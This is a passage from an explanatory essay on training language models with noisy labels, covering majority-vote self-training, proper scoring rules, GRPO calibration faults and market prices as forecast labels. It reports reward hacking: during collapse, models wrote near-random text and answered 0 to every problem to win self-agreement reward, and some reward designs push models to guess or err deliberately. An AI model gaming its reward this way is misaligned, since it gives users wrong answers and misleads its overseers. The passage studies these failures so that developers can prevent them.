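Here *B* is 1 if the answer the model favours is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *V* is the chance that the sampled majority differs from that favoured answer. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, then *V* is at most e^(−2*m*(*p* − ½)²) for *m* samples. As with Condorcet's voters, more samples therefore help only when the favoured answer is right, and the votes alone don't show whether it is. Wang and colleagues' method updates the model more cautiously when the vote is split, which helps with unlucky samples but not when the model is confidently wrong.

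Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.4% on MATH-500 when a majority vote over 64 of its answers decided each question. After training, its single answers averaged 83.4%. Training therefore did more than make the model consistently give the answer it already favoured, since that could not have raised its score above the original majority vote.

Training on majority votes also works almost as well as training on true labels. Wilson and colleagues collected six published comparisons in which neither method trained on the test questions. Majority-vote rewards recovered between 55% and 100% of the gain from true labels, averaging about 82%. Some of that gain may not come from the labels, because three of the six experiments used Qwen models, which can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

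Zuo and colleagues call their explanation "Lucky Hit". When the vote picks a wrong answer, all the other wrong answers still correctly score 0. On the AIME problems, only 37% of the labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the scores were right.

Training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most of the scores are correct. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a question, and only two of them agree. The answer those two share becomes the label, so they are wrongly scored 1 and the other eight are correctly scored 0, which makes 80% of the scores correct. With true scores, all ten would be 0 and GRPO would get no training signal from the question. With the vote, the two matching answers get an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5, so training reinforces the wrong answer that the two share.

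### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared training on majority votes with training on true labels over longer runs. On two sets of maths problems, the two methods worked about equally well. On a third, harder set of about 17,000 problems, majority votes worked about as well as true labels for the first 400 to 600 steps, but then accuracy collapsed while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

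Under this reward, that is a perfect strategy, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this on science questions. After 846 training steps, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams were needed, then answered 0. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula, then answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward. The model could still work through the science, but the training no longer rewarded it for reporting the result.

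In these experiments, only models with extra training in mathematics improved when trained on their own majority vote. A small Llama model that at first failed to improve did so after the researchers trained it on more mathematical text and then on worked solutions, which suggests that the model's starting ability matters a great deal.

Developers have several ways to prevent or delay collapse:

- They can stop in time. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so checking progress on 1% of the problems, with true answers, was enough to find a good stopping point.
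- They can take all the labels from the original model. The labels then stay fixed, so the model can't raise its reward by changing what it votes for. This kept training stable, with results comparable to those of continually updated votes.
- They can train on easier problems. Using only the easiest third delayed collapse, even when the researchers judged easiness by how strongly the model agreed with itself.
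- They can check the vote. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use an outside tool to verify the consensus, because rewarding a popular false answer makes it more popular in the next round.

The first and last of these bring in information from outside the vote. The other two limit the damage without identifying the wrong labels.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

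Wilson and colleagues argue that the success of majority voting seems puzzling because people look at one question at a time. A training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies the total to the model. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority label, but the training step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

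A mistaken label therefore matters mainly for what it adds to the combined effect of all the labels. Mistakes on different questions largely cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions, while whatever the correct labels have in common adds up. But mistakes that push in the same direction also add up.

To make this precise, let *T* be the total adjustment with true labels and *M* the total with majority votes. Both are directions in the space of the model's internal numbers. Then

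*M* = (1 − β)*T* + *E*,

where *E* is at right angles to *T*. The number β measures *shrinkage*, the part of the correct step that the votes fail to deliver, and acts much like a lower learning rate. The length of *E* divided by the length of *T* is the *misdirection*, *R*. Only misdirection turns the step away from the correct direction.

The paper's Proposition 2 gives the size of the misdirection for a batch of *B* questions:

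*R*² = ε × (*s*ₑ/*s*ₜ)² × (1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)ρₜ).

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority label. The typical size of one question's contribution is *s*ₑ for the misdirecting errors and *s*ₜ for the true-label adjustments. ρₑ and ρₜ measure how far these contributions point the same way across questions, where 0 means no shared direction. The formula has the same structure as the one for the effective number of labellers, but it covers errors on different questions rather than different people's errors on one question.

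If ρₑ is 0 and ρₜ is above 0, the misdirection shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however common the errors are. If ρₑ is also above 0, it never falls below a floor of about

ε × (*s*ₑ/*s*ₜ) × √(ρₑ/ρₜ).

The table gives the angle between the majority-vote step and the correct step, assuming that 30% of the majority labels are wrong, errors and true adjustments are equally large, ρₜ is 0.02, and there is no shrinkage.

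| Questions in the batch | Errors with no common direction (ρₑ = 0) | Errors with a common direction (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26° | 26° |
| 256 | 13° | 19° |
| 4,096 | 3° | 17° |
| No limit | 0° | 17° |

This also explains how the correlated errors described earlier can exist without ruining training. Kim's team measured whether different models make the same mistake on one question. The effect on training depends on whether mistakes on different questions have something in common. A model might answer 12 to one sum and 45 to another, both with high confidence, and be wrong each time for unrelated reasons.

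### Measuring the direction of errors

To test the account, Wilson and colleagues took five models from the Qwen and Llama families, before any training, and computed the adjustments that majority votes and true labels would produce from the same answers. They compared the directions of the two adjustments by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

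Even two steps based on true labels differ if they use different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and used the agreement between true labels on the two halves as the benchmark. The last column of the table corrects for the noise from the choice of questions and estimates the cosine for an unlimited batch. (Such an estimate can come out slightly above 1 by chance.)

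| Model | True labels against true labels | Majority votes against true labels | Corrected cosine, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

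On all five models, the two kinds of label pointed in the same direction, within the precision of the measurement. The errors in the majority votes had no more of a shared direction than random rewards did.

The comparison leaves out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because true labels produce no adjustment on them. Majority votes often do, as in the example of ten wrong answers. When the researchers included those questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra errors make small batches noisier, though they would cancel in a large enough batch.

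The most informative experiment kept the number of errors fixed and changed only their pattern. The researchers took the true scores for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers and reversed some at random. In a second version, they reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

| Share of scores reversed | Corrected cosine, random reversals | Corrected cosine, reversals by length |
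|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random reversals did not change the direction of the step, as the theory predicts. If each score has a 30% chance of being reversed, the expected step shrinks to 40% of its original length (1 − 2 × 0.3) but points the same way. The estimate for 30% random reversals was too noisy for the researchers to give an interval. When scores were reversed by length, every question taught the model to prefer short answers. At 20% reversals, this effect overwhelmed most of the useful signal, and at 30% the step pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Krestnikov's small models showed a similar difference between learning from random errors and learning from a single false rule.

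Errors that share a direction survive averaging, but how much harm they do depends on their size. A publicly available reward model had errors at least as well aligned as the reversals by length, yet its corrected cosine was 0.98, an angle of only about 11 degrees.

The criterion may also explain the failure on scatter plots in the chart-reading experiment described earlier. If a model misreads most scatter plots in the same way, its wrong votes on them will reinforce one another. Whether it does misread them in the same way would have to be measured, because accuracy alone can't show this.

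### Where the match breaks down

The close match holds for individual steps, but it does not make whole training runs equivalent. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with true labels and once with majority votes, and tested both versions on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Training signal | Gain for a single answer | Gain for a majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
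| True labels | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Majority-vote training thus nearly matched training on true labels for single-answer accuracy, but mostly because the model learned to give on its first attempt answers it could already reach by voting. It also corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard problems with a wrong majority before training, 13 had a correct one afterwards, about three times the rate expected from resampling alone. None of these problems was in the training set, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems. True labels still improved the majority vote much more. Doubling the batch size didn't close this gap, so noise within each training step can't fully explain it.

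Errors may also build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the errors in the majority-vote updates pointed slightly in the same direction and accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. The gap between the reward and the model's real accuracy widened from 9 to 15 points in the majority-vote run but hardly changed in the run with true labels.

I expect collapse to be the extreme case of this, because labeling every question 0 is an error with a common direction. But the theory doesn't predict when collapse will begin. The training runs lasted only 26 steps of 256 problems, or about 6,700 problems. The model in Shafayat's experiment had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 problems when its accuracy peaked, so these runs may have ended just before accuracy would have started to fall.

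Fixed labels are safer than updated ones over a long run because they can't drift with the model, but the model may learn less from them per step. Wilson's team found that at step 20, labels from the untrained model were almost as accurate as current ones but delivered only 63% of the correct step, compared with 98% for current votes.

There is also some evidence that errors specific to individual questions can do harm. Rahman and colleagues replaced some true labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer to each question. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, but Llama models deteriorated at 50%. The training went through the same 2,048 questions about 15 times, so the models could have memorised wrong answers. Nobody measured whether the errors had a common direction, so this isn't a clear counterexample.

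All of these gradient measurements used maths problems, and the full training runs used a single small model. Nearly any maths problem can teach a model to reason carefully and state its answer clearly, so correct labels on some problems can make up for wrong labels on others. This may be less true in other subjects.

### What the criterion suggests about human labels

Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail where misconceptions are widespread. They did not test human labels, so I am inferring that their criterion also applies to them.

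The formula doesn't depend on who made the mistakes. Careless workers make mistakes on unrelated questions, so their labels should mostly slow training down. Workers who think that bats are birds make the same mistake on every photo of a bat, so their errors should add up. So should the errors of raters who prefer agreement or length, since they can favour it on almost any prompt. Collecting labels for more questions would help with the careless workers but not with the other two groups.

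A majority vote among people removes scattered mistakes but keeps common ones. It may therefore lower the error rate but leave a worse mix of errors than single labels do, because a larger share of the remaining errors may be in the same direction.

The criterion gives more reassurance about general skills than about particular facts. If most people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, their mistake needn't make a model worse at other questions, so by the criterion it would do little harm to the batch as a whole. But correct labels on other questions don't reveal Pennsylvania's capital either, and the model will probably learn the wrong label if it sees it often enough.

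A developer could measure the problem before training on human labels, but would need checked answers for a random sample of questions. The comparisons above used between 151 and 636 questions per model. The developer would compute the adjustment from the human labels on one half of the sample and from the checked answers on the other half, then see whether the two adjustments agree as closely as they do when both are computed from checked answers.

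## Proper scoring rules and what they reward

A developer with checked answers or resolved events still needs a rule for turning each one into a reward. Some rules train a model to guess, and others train it to answer every question with 0% or 100%. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, avoid both problems.

Weather forecasting had this problem long before machine learning did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters often found it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather, and so "hedged" to improve their scores. He proposed scoring probabilities by squared error instead.

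### Why honesty minimises squared error

Let *p* be the probability that the evidence supports and *q* the forecast. With probability *p* the event happens and the penalty is (1 − *q*)². Otherwise the penalty is *q*². The expected penalty is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* = *p*. The bill in the running example has a best probability of 0.7, so an honest forecast receives an average penalty of 0.21. The average penalty rises to 0.22 for a forecast of 0.6, 0.25 for 0.9, and 0.30 for 1.

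Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large. In his example of ten real forecasts, it rained three times and the score was 0.19. A forecaster who knew only that frequency and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier warned that anyone who tried to beat the system by forecasting only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, was "fooling nobody but himself".

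Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast does equally well. Squared error is strictly proper. A rule that marks a forecast right whenever it falls on the correct side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper. Under that rule, forecasts of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 for the bill all have the same 70% chance of being marked right, so training a model on it doesn't favor 0.7 over 0.99.

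There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and all of them can be built from a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upwards throughout. A forecast of *q* selects the straight line that touches the curve at *q*. The forecaster's score is the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability *p*, the expected score is therefore the line's height at *p*. The line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the expected score is highest when *q* = *p*. The curve *p*² − *p* gives squared error. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), a survey, McCarthy described the general form in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, Savage used such rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery gave the fully general version in 2007.

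### The logarithmic rule and confident errors

The other common choice is the *logarithmic rule*, or cross-entropy. Its penalty is −log *q* if the event happens and −log(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. The expected penalty is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). Its slope is zero where *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which again gives *q* = *p*.

The two rules differ most when a confident forecast is wrong. The table uses natural logarithms and a best probability of 0.7.

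| Forecast | Squared error if the bill fails | Log penalty if the bill fails | Expected squared error | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.30 | infinite |

Under squared error, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 100% adds only about 0.02 to the loss if the event doesn't happen. Squared error therefore gives a model little training signal about rare events. Forecasting 0% for an event with a 1% chance adds just 0.0001 to the expected loss compared with forecasting 1%, whereas the logarithmic rule makes the expected loss infinite. But under the logarithmic rule a single confident mistake can dominate a whole training batch, so developers usually cap the penalty.

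The cap has a small drawback, which is that the scoring rule is no longer proper. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this for the logarithmic score they used in training a language model to search the news and forecast events. Their score treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. If an outcome has a 1 in 2,000 chance and it happens, the penalty is the same whether the model gave it that chance or zero, so the model does slightly better by giving it zero.

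### The same rule with the crowd's number as the target

The derivation for squared error assumed that the target was the outcome. If the developer scores the forecast against the crowd's 0.6 instead, the penalty is (*q* − 0.6)² and the best answer is 0.6. Cross-entropy gives the same result, because −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*) is also lowest at 0.6. Under either rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 gets a worse score for reporting 0.7 than for reporting 0.6. A proper rule rewards honesty only about the target that the developer supplies.

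Squared error rewards a model for predicting the average value of its target, given the information it has. That average is how often such events happen if the targets are outcomes, or the average price traders set given similar information if the targets are market prices.

If the committee chair drops her support but the market price stays at 0.6, a model that correctly moves to 0.4 loses 0.04 when scored against the price. When scored against the outcome, it does better by 0.04 on average than a model that stays at 0.6. The price may still be the better label because it is less noisy, but the developer has to decide that separately from the choice of scoring rule.

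### Rewards for certainty and for guessing

Using the plain distance between forecast and outcome, instead of its square, seems harmless. The expected distance is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − (2*p* − 1)*q*.

This is linear in *q*, so the best forecast is 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if it is below. For the bill, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30. Paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave the actual outcome creates the same incentive.

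The problem comes from combining absolute error with a target that can only be 0 or 1. If the target is instead the crowd's 0.6, absolute error is smallest when the forecast is 0.6.

For questions with many possible answers, developers commonly give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason models state falsehoods confidently. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so a model that always guesses will, on average, outscore one with the same knowledge that admits when it doesn't know.

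Suppose a model trained with GRPO answers the birthday question 16 times, saying "I don't know" 15 times and guessing once. If the guess is wrong, all 16 answers score 0 and training changes nothing. If the guess is right, its advantage is about +3.9, while each "I don't know" gets −0.26. Over many such questions, training reinforces guessing and never discourages it.

The same scoring is common in the tests developers use to compare their models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

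Kalai and colleagues trace a model's falsehoods to pretraining rather than to scoring, because a model can't learn arbitrary facts that it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring would explain why the model doesn't learn to admit ignorance instead in later training.

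One fix is to give partial credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, the model scores best on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tested rewards for abstaining and found that moderate ones could cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A higher reward makes the model abstain more, including on some questions it would have got right.

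### Adding a reward for stated confidence

A threshold tells users only whether the model's confidence was above or below it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* along with each answer, and used the reward

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is *p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to

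*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model therefore does best to state its real confidence, and then to choose the answer with the highest chance of being correct.

Both terms are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0. An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated with 70% confidence, would lose 0.21 on average. With the correctness term added, the absurd answer still scores 0, but the honest one scores 0.49 on average.

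Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic penalty brings the problem back. If the model honestly reports a 50% chance of being right, it earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. With correctness and the penalty weighted equally, the model would gain by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite weight on correctness removes this incentive entirely, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

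The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table shows *calibration error*, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

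| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to predict confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

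The Brier term nearly eliminated miscalibration on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. Using a second model achieved most of the same improvement, but requires training and running two large models. On unfamiliar datasets, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training, while the Brier term roughly halved the original error. The remaining average gap of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question.

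The new reward accounted for most of the improvement, although it also came with instructions to analyse possible mistakes before stating a confidence. Giving those instructions to the model with the right-or-wrong reward only reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing them from the model with the Brier term raised its error to 0.09.

The model's stated confidence is its estimate of how likely its answer is to match the answer key. If a developer took the key from a majority vote, the same reward would teach the model to predict how likely its answer is to match the majority's. A well-calibrated model could then be 95% confident that each of the photos of bats shows a bird.

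### How GRPO can undo a proper rule

A developer can choose a proper rule and still train an overconfident model, because the training algorithm changes the scores before using them. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that one step in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, causes overconfidence when outcomes involve chance.

Suppose the model makes four forecasts for the bill, 0.68, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.72, and the reward for each is the negative of its squared error.

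| Training signal for 0.72 | Bill passes | Bill fails | Average, if 70% of such bills pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus the group's average | +0.012 | −0.028 | about 0 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1.25 | −1.27 | +0.49 |

Without the division, each failed bill lowers the forecast more than twice as much as each passed bill raises it. Failed bills are less than half as common, so the total effects balance. With the division, each failure and each passage move the forecast by almost the same amount, so it shifts toward the more common outcome.

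The same is true for any closely spaced forecasts near *q*. Raising a forecast by a small amount *d* improves its score by about 2(1 − *q*)*d* if the event happens and worsens it by about 2*qd* if it doesn't. On average, the change is

2*p*(1 − *q*)*d* − 2(1 − *p*)*qd* = 2(*p* − *q*)*d*,

which is zero at *q* = *p*, as it should be. But the standard deviation of the group's scores is also proportional to 1 − *q* in the first case and to *q* in the second. Dividing by it cancels those factors, and each outcome then pushes with equal force. The net push is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, wherever the forecasts currently are. For an event with a probability of 0.7 it is always +0.4, so the forecast drifts towards 1. An event with a probability of 0.3 drifts towards 0.

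Absolute error produces the same push. Once a model's forecasts bunch together, the division in effect replaces the Brier score with absolute error. The same happens with the logarithmic rule, because the cancellation doesn't depend on how steep the penalty is.

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. They show that, with large groups, the update moves the forecast towards a distorted set of probabilities. These are the true probabilities, each divided by the spread of scores under that outcome, then rescaled to add up to 1. With two outcomes and closely spaced forecasts, the distorted odds equal the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the true probability is 0.7, a model that correctly forecasts 0.7 is therefore pushed towards 0.84, and from there towards 0.93, as if it had received the same evidence again each time. With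 more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". The model could choose any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With standard GRPO, it learned to predict 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category with a rate above one half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on real laboratory results to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. Both experiments used the logarithmic reward.

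| Training method | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |

The fix is to subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. Models trained with PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning methods that skip this division, were also well calibrated. Accuracy barely changed in either experiment, so a developer who checked only how often the model picked the right side would not notice the fault.

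Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger model, with 106 billion parameters. They used the many-outcome Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.731. Training with the logarithmic reward worsened the score to 0.779 with the division and improved it to 0.687 without it. With the Brier reward, the scores were 0.763 and 0.673, though part of that gap came from a larger number of unusable answers.

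Developers probably took a while to notice the fault because they first used GRPO for mathematics. A maths problem has a fixed answer, so pushing the model towards certainty in the correct answer does no harm.

A fixed crowd forecast doesn't trigger the fault either. If the crowd's forecast is 0.6, dividing the update by a positive number changes its size, but it still moves the model towards 0.6. A developer who used standard GRPO to compare crowd labels with outcomes could therefore find that training on outcomes produces overconfident models, and wrongly blame the outcomes when the division caused the error.

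### Evidence, chance and the choice of questions

Even with the right target and a sound algorithm, a proper rule only rewards a forecaster for reporting what its evidence supports. Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's expected shortfall into an *information gap*, from evidence it failed to find, and a *reporting gap*, from misjudging the evidence it has. A forecaster that never finds the document about the committee chair gets its best expected score by saying 0.7, although someone with all the available evidence would say 0.4. If the model searches for its own evidence, outcome rewards can also improve the search, but in their experiments better reporting contributed several times as much to the improvement as better evidence did.

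Chance also limits how much can be learned from a score. The term *p*(1 − *p*) remains however good the forecast is, and it can hide real differences in skill. On bills with a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 beats one of 0.6 by only 0.01 on average, and the worse forecast gets the better score on three bills in ten. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent bills.

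The same term makes the average penalty much lower on some questions than on others. A forecaster who gives the true probability receives an average penalty of 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance, but only about 0.01 for one with a 1% chance. Forecasters who choose their own questions can therefore get excellent scores by sticking to near-certainties, and scores are comparable only when everyone answers the same set. The choice of questions also affects what a model learns. Ye and colleagues took their training questions from Polymarket and acknowledge that these may underrepresent events outside its users' interests. A model trained on them gets no direct reward for accuracy on questions that Polymarket doesn't cover.

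## Market prices or outcomes as the label for a forecast

A proper scoring rule can train a model towards market prices or outcomes, so the developer still has to choose between them. The choice depends mainly on how far prices usually are from the true probability and how many similar questions the model can learn from.

### How many outcomes it takes to beat a price

Suppose a model learns from *n* comparable questions, each with a true probability of *p*, and its forecast ends up at the average of their labels. A single outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so if the labels are outcomes, the forecast has an expected squared error of

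*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

If the labels are prices with a shared bias *b* and a random error of variance *v*, the earlier formula for shared and random error gives

*b*² + *v*/*n*.

Outcomes become the better label once *n* is larger than

(*p*(1 − *p*) − *v*)/*b*².

The first comparison between the crowd and outcomes left out *v*, but including it changes little. If *p* is 0.7 and *v* is 0.0025 (a typical scatter in prices of 5 percentage points), outcomes still become the better label after about 21 questions when *b* is 0.10. When *b* is 0.02, they become better after about 519 questions instead of 525. Halving the bias, by contrast, quadruples the number of outcomes needed.

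The table gives the typical error of the forecast, which is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Comparable questions | Outcomes | Prices, *b* = 0.10 | Prices, *b* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.112 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.100 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.020 |

Training a model in small steps has much the same effect as averaging its labels. If each step moves the forecast a fraction η of the way towards the latest label, the forecast ends up fluctuating around the labels' average, with as much variance as an average of (2 − η)/η labels. Each step should therefore cover about 9% of the distance to match an average of 21 outcomes, and about 0.4% to match an average of 519. Smaller steps take longer, however. The forecast gets halfway from its starting point to the labels' average in about 7 questions with 9% steps, but needs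 about 180 with 0.4% steps. Because prices are less noisy than outcomes, a developer can take larger steps with them, so we expect training on prices to improve a model faster at first.

The formula for outcomes is optimistic in two ways. First, *n* counts only questions similar enough to teach the model the same thing, and a training set of 10,000 questions may include very few about parliamentary bills. Second, the outcomes may be correlated. If the fate of every bill depends on whether one government survives, the bills will tend to pass or fail together. With a correlation of *r* between outcomes, the expected squared error of their average never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*r*, for the same reason that a thousand correlated raters can be no more informative than five independent ones. If *r* is 0.05, this floor is 0.0105, so however many such outcomes the developer collects, their average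 will be less accurate than a price with a bias of 0.10, which has a squared error of 0.01. The developer would need bills from other years or other parliaments. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and then does badly in a downturn.

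### How biased prices are

The bias differs from market to market. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) measured it for parlays, which are bets that pay only if several predicted sports results all happen. Parlays priced at 0.30 won about 24% of the time, and those priced at 0.40 won about 30%. With the same scatter as before, outcomes would become the better label after about 50 questions at a price of 0.30 and about 21 at 0.40. Win rates were 2 to 10 percentage points below the price across nearly the whole price range, which looks more like a flat markup than a misjudgement by bettors. A model trained on these prices would learn the markup as part of the probability. Bets on single results followed a different pattern, so the parlay figures are a poor guide to other markets.

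A small bias is hard to detect. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined 160 resolved Polymarket contracts with prices of up to 0.55. About 60 would have resolved "yes" if the prices had been right, but 50 did, so the contracts were overpriced by an average of 6 percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 6 contracts, so a gap of 10 is only weak evidence of bias. The gap was larger for contracts priced between 0.20 and 0.30, of which 12% resolved "yes" instead of about 25%. But there were only 33 of them, and this was the most extreme of ten price bands, so the paper warns against quoting that figure alone.

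Detecting a bias of *b* at two standard errors takes about 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*b*² outcomes. For the bill, that is 84 outcomes if the bias is 0.10 and 2,100 if it is 0.02. Both are about four times the number needed for outcomes to become the better label. A developer may therefore have enough outcomes to do better than prices long before they can show that the prices are biased.

### A later price as a third label

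Lee and colleagues suggest a third label, the market price some time after the question was asked. In their example, someone asks in December whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June, early test results arrive in February, and the flight succeeds in March. The February price can serve as the label for the December question.

The bill shows why this might work. Suppose a committee votes on it first and has a 60% chance of approving it. The bill has a 90% chance of passing if the committee approves it and a 40% chance if the committee rejects it, so its probability of passing today is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. The crowd wrongly gives the committee only a 40% chance of approving, so the price today is 0.6. After the committee votes, that mistake no longer affects the price, which moves to about 0.9 or 0.4. Over many such bills, the later prices average about 0.7.

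The later price varies more than today's price because it depends on how the committee votes, but less than the outcome because it leaves out the luck that comes after the vote. The table assumes that the later price still has a bias of 0.02 and the same random scatter as today's price.

| Label | Bias | Variance of one label | Number of comparable questions for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
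| Price today | 0.10 | 0.0025 | Up to 6 |
| Price after the committee's vote | 0.02 | 0.0625 | 7 to 368 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0.21 | 369 or more |

A simulation by Lee and colleagues produced the same ordering of bias and variance. The later price did best with a moderate number of questions, when forecasters had badly misjudged the chance of the intermediate event. The simulation averaged labels and didn't train a model on them, so the result supports the reasoning but is little evidence of how large the benefit would be in practice. Lee and colleagues recommend using the price at the time of the question for rare events, such as American presidential elections, and using outcomes when there are many similar cases.

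Later prices also let developers train on questions that haven't resolved yet. For questions without a market, Lee and colleagues propose using the model's own later forecast, since it can draw on news that has come out since the first one. This could extend training to questions with no clear resolution, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education. But if the model misreads that news in the same way each time, training will teach it to predict its own misreading.

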